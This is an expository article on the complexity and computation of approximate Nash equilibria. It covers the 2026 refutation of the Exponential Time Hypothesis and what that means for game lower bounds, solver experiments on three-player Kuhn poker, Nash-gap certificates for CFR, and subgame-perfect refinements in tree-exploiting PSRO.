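Researchers have tried to prove that approximate equilibria cannot be computed in less than quasi-polynomial time. Their proofs depend on unproved hypotheses, one of which was disproved in October 2026.

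The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) stated that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above 0, where n is the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)), apart from a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it separately. Both companies have computer-checked proofs.

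Some lower bounds for games relied on this hypothesis. Braverman, Kun Ko and Weinstein used it in 2015 to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with close to the highest total payoff requires quasi-polynomial time. The result is directly relevant to the selection problem because total payoff is one criterion for choosing among equilibria. The refutation leaves this bound unproven but doesn't disprove it, since it doesn't provide a faster algorithm for games. Fortnow makes the same point about the consequences of ETH in general.

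A slightly weaker bound may still hold under a weaker hypothesis. The new algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a factor of log n, so 3-SAT could still require time 2^(n^c) for every c below 1. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues that Stearns and Hunt's 1990 hypothesis about satisfiability remains plausible. According to *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), theorists disagree about whether another replacement, "weak ETH", is reasonable.

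Rubinstein's 2016 lower bound instead relies on a hypothesis about PPAD. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) states the hypothesis as a claim that End-of-Line needs time 2^n, where n is the length of the two programs and the exponent may be smaller by a factor of some power of log n. Rubinstein proved that, if so, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game takes quasi-polynomial time for some fixed ε. The 2026 paper extends the bound to every ε below 1 for games with a larger but fixed number of players.

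Rubinstein's hypothesis is distinct from ETH but related to it. Writing End-of-Line as a 3-SAT problem takes a number of variables proportional to the size of the two programs, so the new algorithm also speeds up End-of-Line. A version of Rubinstein's hypothesis that required time 2^(cn), where n is the size of the programs, would therefore have failed along with ETH. The actual version still stands because it allows for logarithmic factors, and the new algorithm gains less than one such factor. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar limit for certain graph problems, where translating them into 3-SAT takes about n·log n variables and the speed-up disappears.

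*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, September 2026) strengthens Rubinstein's bound. It shows that the exponent log N/ε² in the 2003 algorithm is essentially the best possible even when ε shrinks as the game grows. Earlier work had ruled out only exponents up to about log N/ε. The new results, which GPT-5.6-sol ultra generated, assume Rubinstein's hypothesis and a second conjecture, "PCP for PPAD". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" among the results of an internal OpenAI model. That theorem appears to establish the second conjecture. If so, only Rubinstein's hypothesis, about End-of-Line, remains unproved. Golowich also proved a bound for another type of game, but that bound assumed ETH itself and is no longer supported.

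This does not change what solvers can do in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is equivalent to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Three-player Kuhn poker, with and without dominated actions

Hardness results describe the worst case, so a small three-player game may still be solvable. Ganzfried tested this on three-player Kuhn poker in *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025; published in *Games* in 2026).

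The rules are the same as in the two-player game, except that the deck has an ace as well as the jack, queen and king. The game has 601 nodes and 48 information sets, 16 per player.

Ganzfried's program looks for strategies that are best responses to each other. For a single stage, let x, y and z be the three players' mixed strategies and u_1(i, j, k) player 1's payoff when the players choose moves i, j and k. The conditions for player 1 are:

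- r_i = v_1 − Σ y_j·z_k·u_1(i, j, k), summing over all j and k, with no r_i below zero
- x_i·r_i = 0 for every move i
- Σ x_i = 1, with no x_i below zero.

Here v_1 is the payoff from player 1's best response, and r_i is how much player 1 loses by choosing move i instead. Under the second condition, player 1 can use only moves for which r_i is 0. The other two players have the same kind of conditions. For poker, Ganzfried replaces the move probabilities with sequence weights and uses one number like v_1 for each information set.

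In a two-player zero-sum game, these conditions are equivalent to a linear program. With three players, the payoff contains products of two unknowns, such as y_j·z_k, so the constraints are quadratic. In the heads-and-tails game, for example, player 3's condition was 3xy = 1.

Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, handles a product w = xy by first allowing w a range of values. If x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, then at x = y = 1/2 it allows any w from 0 to 1/2, though the true product is 1/4. It then splits the range of x or y and repeats the calculation. With x restricted to between 0 and 1/2, it allows only w = 1/4 at this point. It keeps splitting ranges until it finds a solution within the required precision or rules out every range.

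Earlier researchers had found equilibria that never use certain actions, such as calling a bet with the jack or folding the ace to a bet. Ganzfried removed these dominated actions by setting their probabilities to zero. The results were:

| | Full game | Dominated actions removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Nodes where a player chooses** | 288 | 252 |
| **Endings** | 312 | 162 |
| **Product constraints after Gurobi's simplification** | 396 | 201 |
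| **Ganzfried's program** | No solution in 24 hours | 2.47 seconds |
| **Gambit's *logit* method** | 2 min 34 s | 43 seconds |

The solution of the reduced game is exact to within rounding, since no player can gain more than 1.4 × 10^−17 by deviating. Gambit's method starts with players who often make mistakes and follows the equilibrium as the mistakes become rarer. In its solution of the reduced game, a player could still gain about 1.7 × 10^−5 by deviating.

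Removing the dominated actions halves the number of product constraints but makes the program at least 35,000 times faster. However, these actions were identified in an earlier analysis of this game, and Ganzfried's polynomial-time test for finding dominated actions works only with two players. The speedup was also shown for a single game, which has unusually many dominated actions.

A later paper shows that the full game wasn't as hard as the 24-hour failure suggested. The original program set no upper limit on the losses r_i and no limits at all on the values at the information sets. Without finite limits, Gurobi can't narrow the range of a product effectively. Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, calculates limits that don't exclude any equilibrium. For instance, payoffs in this game range from −2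 to 4, so no action can lose more than 6 compared with the best response. The table gives the time to solve the full game in seconds:

| Limits on losses | No limits on values | Same limit for all values | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | No solution in 300 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| **Same limit for all losses** | 1.8 | 16.3 | 2.6 |
| **Separate limits** | 13.5 | 3.3 | 10.7 |

With the right limits, the full game took 0.6 seconds, compared with 9.7 seconds for the reduced game without limits on the same software. Removing dominated actions was therefore unnecessary, and using limits instead was faster. Tighter limits don't always help, perhaps because they change the order in which Gurobi splits the ranges. Each timing comes from one run with one random seed, so the differences between settings may not carry over to other games.

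The example also shows that a three-player zero-sum game can have equilibria with different payoffs. In the solution from Ganzfried's program, players 1 and 2 each lose 1/48 of a chip per hand, or about 0.0208, and player 3 wins 1/24, or about 0.0417. In Gambit's solution, player 2 loses about the same amount, but player 1 loses 0.0276, about a third more, and player 3 wins 0.0484.

### Measuring how close a strategy is to equilibrium

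For larger games, researchers usually run counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), even though it isn't guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games. In three-player Kuhn poker it came very close to one, with no player able to gain more than 0.0045 by deviating. In general, low regret guarantees only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play that no player could improve on by committing to a different strategy in advance.

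The meeting game shows the difference. Suppose the friends play Up and Left in one round, Down and Right in the next, and keep alternating. Each earns 1.5 on average and would have earned at most 1 by always making the same move, so neither has positive regret. But each player's average strategy is an equal mixture of the two moves. If both play these average strategies independently, they miss each other half the time and earn only 0.75 on average. Either could then get 1 by always choosing their preferred place, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium.

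The largest gain available to any player is the *Nash gap*, which here is 0.25. In two-player games, Li and Huang show that it follows exactly from two quantities that a solver can track. For each player,

gain from deviating = regret + (average payoff during the run − payoff of the average strategies).

In the example, this is (1 − 1.5) + (1.5 − 0.75) = 0.25. In a zero-sum game the two players' bracketed terms cancel, so low regret for both is enough. The solver has to measure these terms in a general-sum game because they don't cancel there.

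Li and Huang replace the exact regret with an upper bound that CFR's running totals already provide. The result is a certificate, a number that the Nash gap can't exceed. With three or more players, the average of the opponents' joint play can differ from the product of their average strategies, so the certificate needs a correction. They can either bound the correction from the running totals or calculate it exactly with an extra pass through the tree for each affected player.

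They used the certificates to choose among the results of 16 solvers on 64 general-sum versions of Leduc poker, a small research game with two betting rounds. The procedure runs all the solvers, records a certificate at regular intervals and returns the strategy with the lowest certificate. A game counts as solved if the Nash gap is at most 10^−5. The procedure solved 57 of the 64 games, the same number as when the best strategy was chosen by computing every Nash gap exactly. It solved 59 of another 64 games and 57 of a third set. The version with the exact correction certified all of these solutions.

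A neural method trained for such games reportedly solves 96 per cent, compared with 89 per cent here. But its score uses the lowest Nash gap found at about 19 points during each run, and choosing which strategy to keep requires computing all of those gaps. In three-player Leduc poker, the procedure selected a strategy with a certified Nash gap of at most 2.83 × 10^−6, compared with about 10^−3 for the neural method.

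The certificate saves little computation in these games. Computing the Nash gap exactly takes one pass through the tree per player, about as much work as one solver iteration, and the version with the exact correction takes about as long. The certificate also doesn't help the solvers converge. In the seven games of the first set that the procedure didn't solve, measuring the gap exactly didn't reveal a solution either.

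### Learning a game tree from simulations

CFR and Ganzfried's program both need the whole game tree, but some games are available only as simulators. Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO) extends the double oracle to such games. Each strategy it adds is a neural network trained in the simulator as an approximate best response. The restricted game is usually a single payoff table with one row or column per network. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) instead uses a simplified game tree, which can represent what players learn between stages.

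Each branch for a player's move in this tree represents a network that chooses the actual moves in the simulator. Adding every new network at every information set could make the tree grow exponentially, so the program adds new networks only at selected sets.

A tree also allows a choice of equilibrium that a payoff table hides. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can include bad moves at positions the players never reach. For example, a player in a negotiation might threaten to walk away from any offer below 8, even though walking away yields only 3. If the other player always offers 8, nobody tests the threat, and the strategies form an equilibrium. A network trained as a best response to this strategy would learn to give in to a threat that a sensible player wouldn't carry out. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the player would accept an offer of 4 if the only alternative were walking away with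 3.

Konicki and colleagues compute such an equilibrium by solving the smallest subgames of the model first and replacing each with its payoffs. They tested the method on two kinds of game:

- **Bargain.** Two players take turns proposing how to divide a set of items. Each has private values for the items and a private outside offer that they receive if the talks fail. They can reveal whether that offer is high or low.
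- **GenGoof.** This general-sum game is loosely based on Goofspiel. In each round, chance picks one of the remaining events, both players choose one of K actions without seeing the other's choice, and each receives a random reward that depends on the event and the two actions. There are K − 1 rounds.

Even with K = 5, GenGoof has about 47 million endings (5! × 5^8). Training against subgame-perfect equilibria brought the strategies close to equilibrium in fewer rounds of PSRO than training against ordinary Nash equilibria.

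GenGoof leaves out part of what makes Goofspiel difficult. Players keep all K actions throughout, and the rewards seem to depend only on the current round, so an early choice doesn't limit what a player can do later. Subgame perfection has less effect when information stays private, because a subgame can begin only at a position that all players can identify. Bargain has fewer such positions than GenGoof.

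The method doesn't settle which equilibrium to use when there are several. In the cooperation game, all 117 equilibria are subgame perfect, and total payoffs range from 1.75 each to 6 each. A program that solves the second stage the same way after every first-stage result would never find the equilibrium in which both players cooperate.
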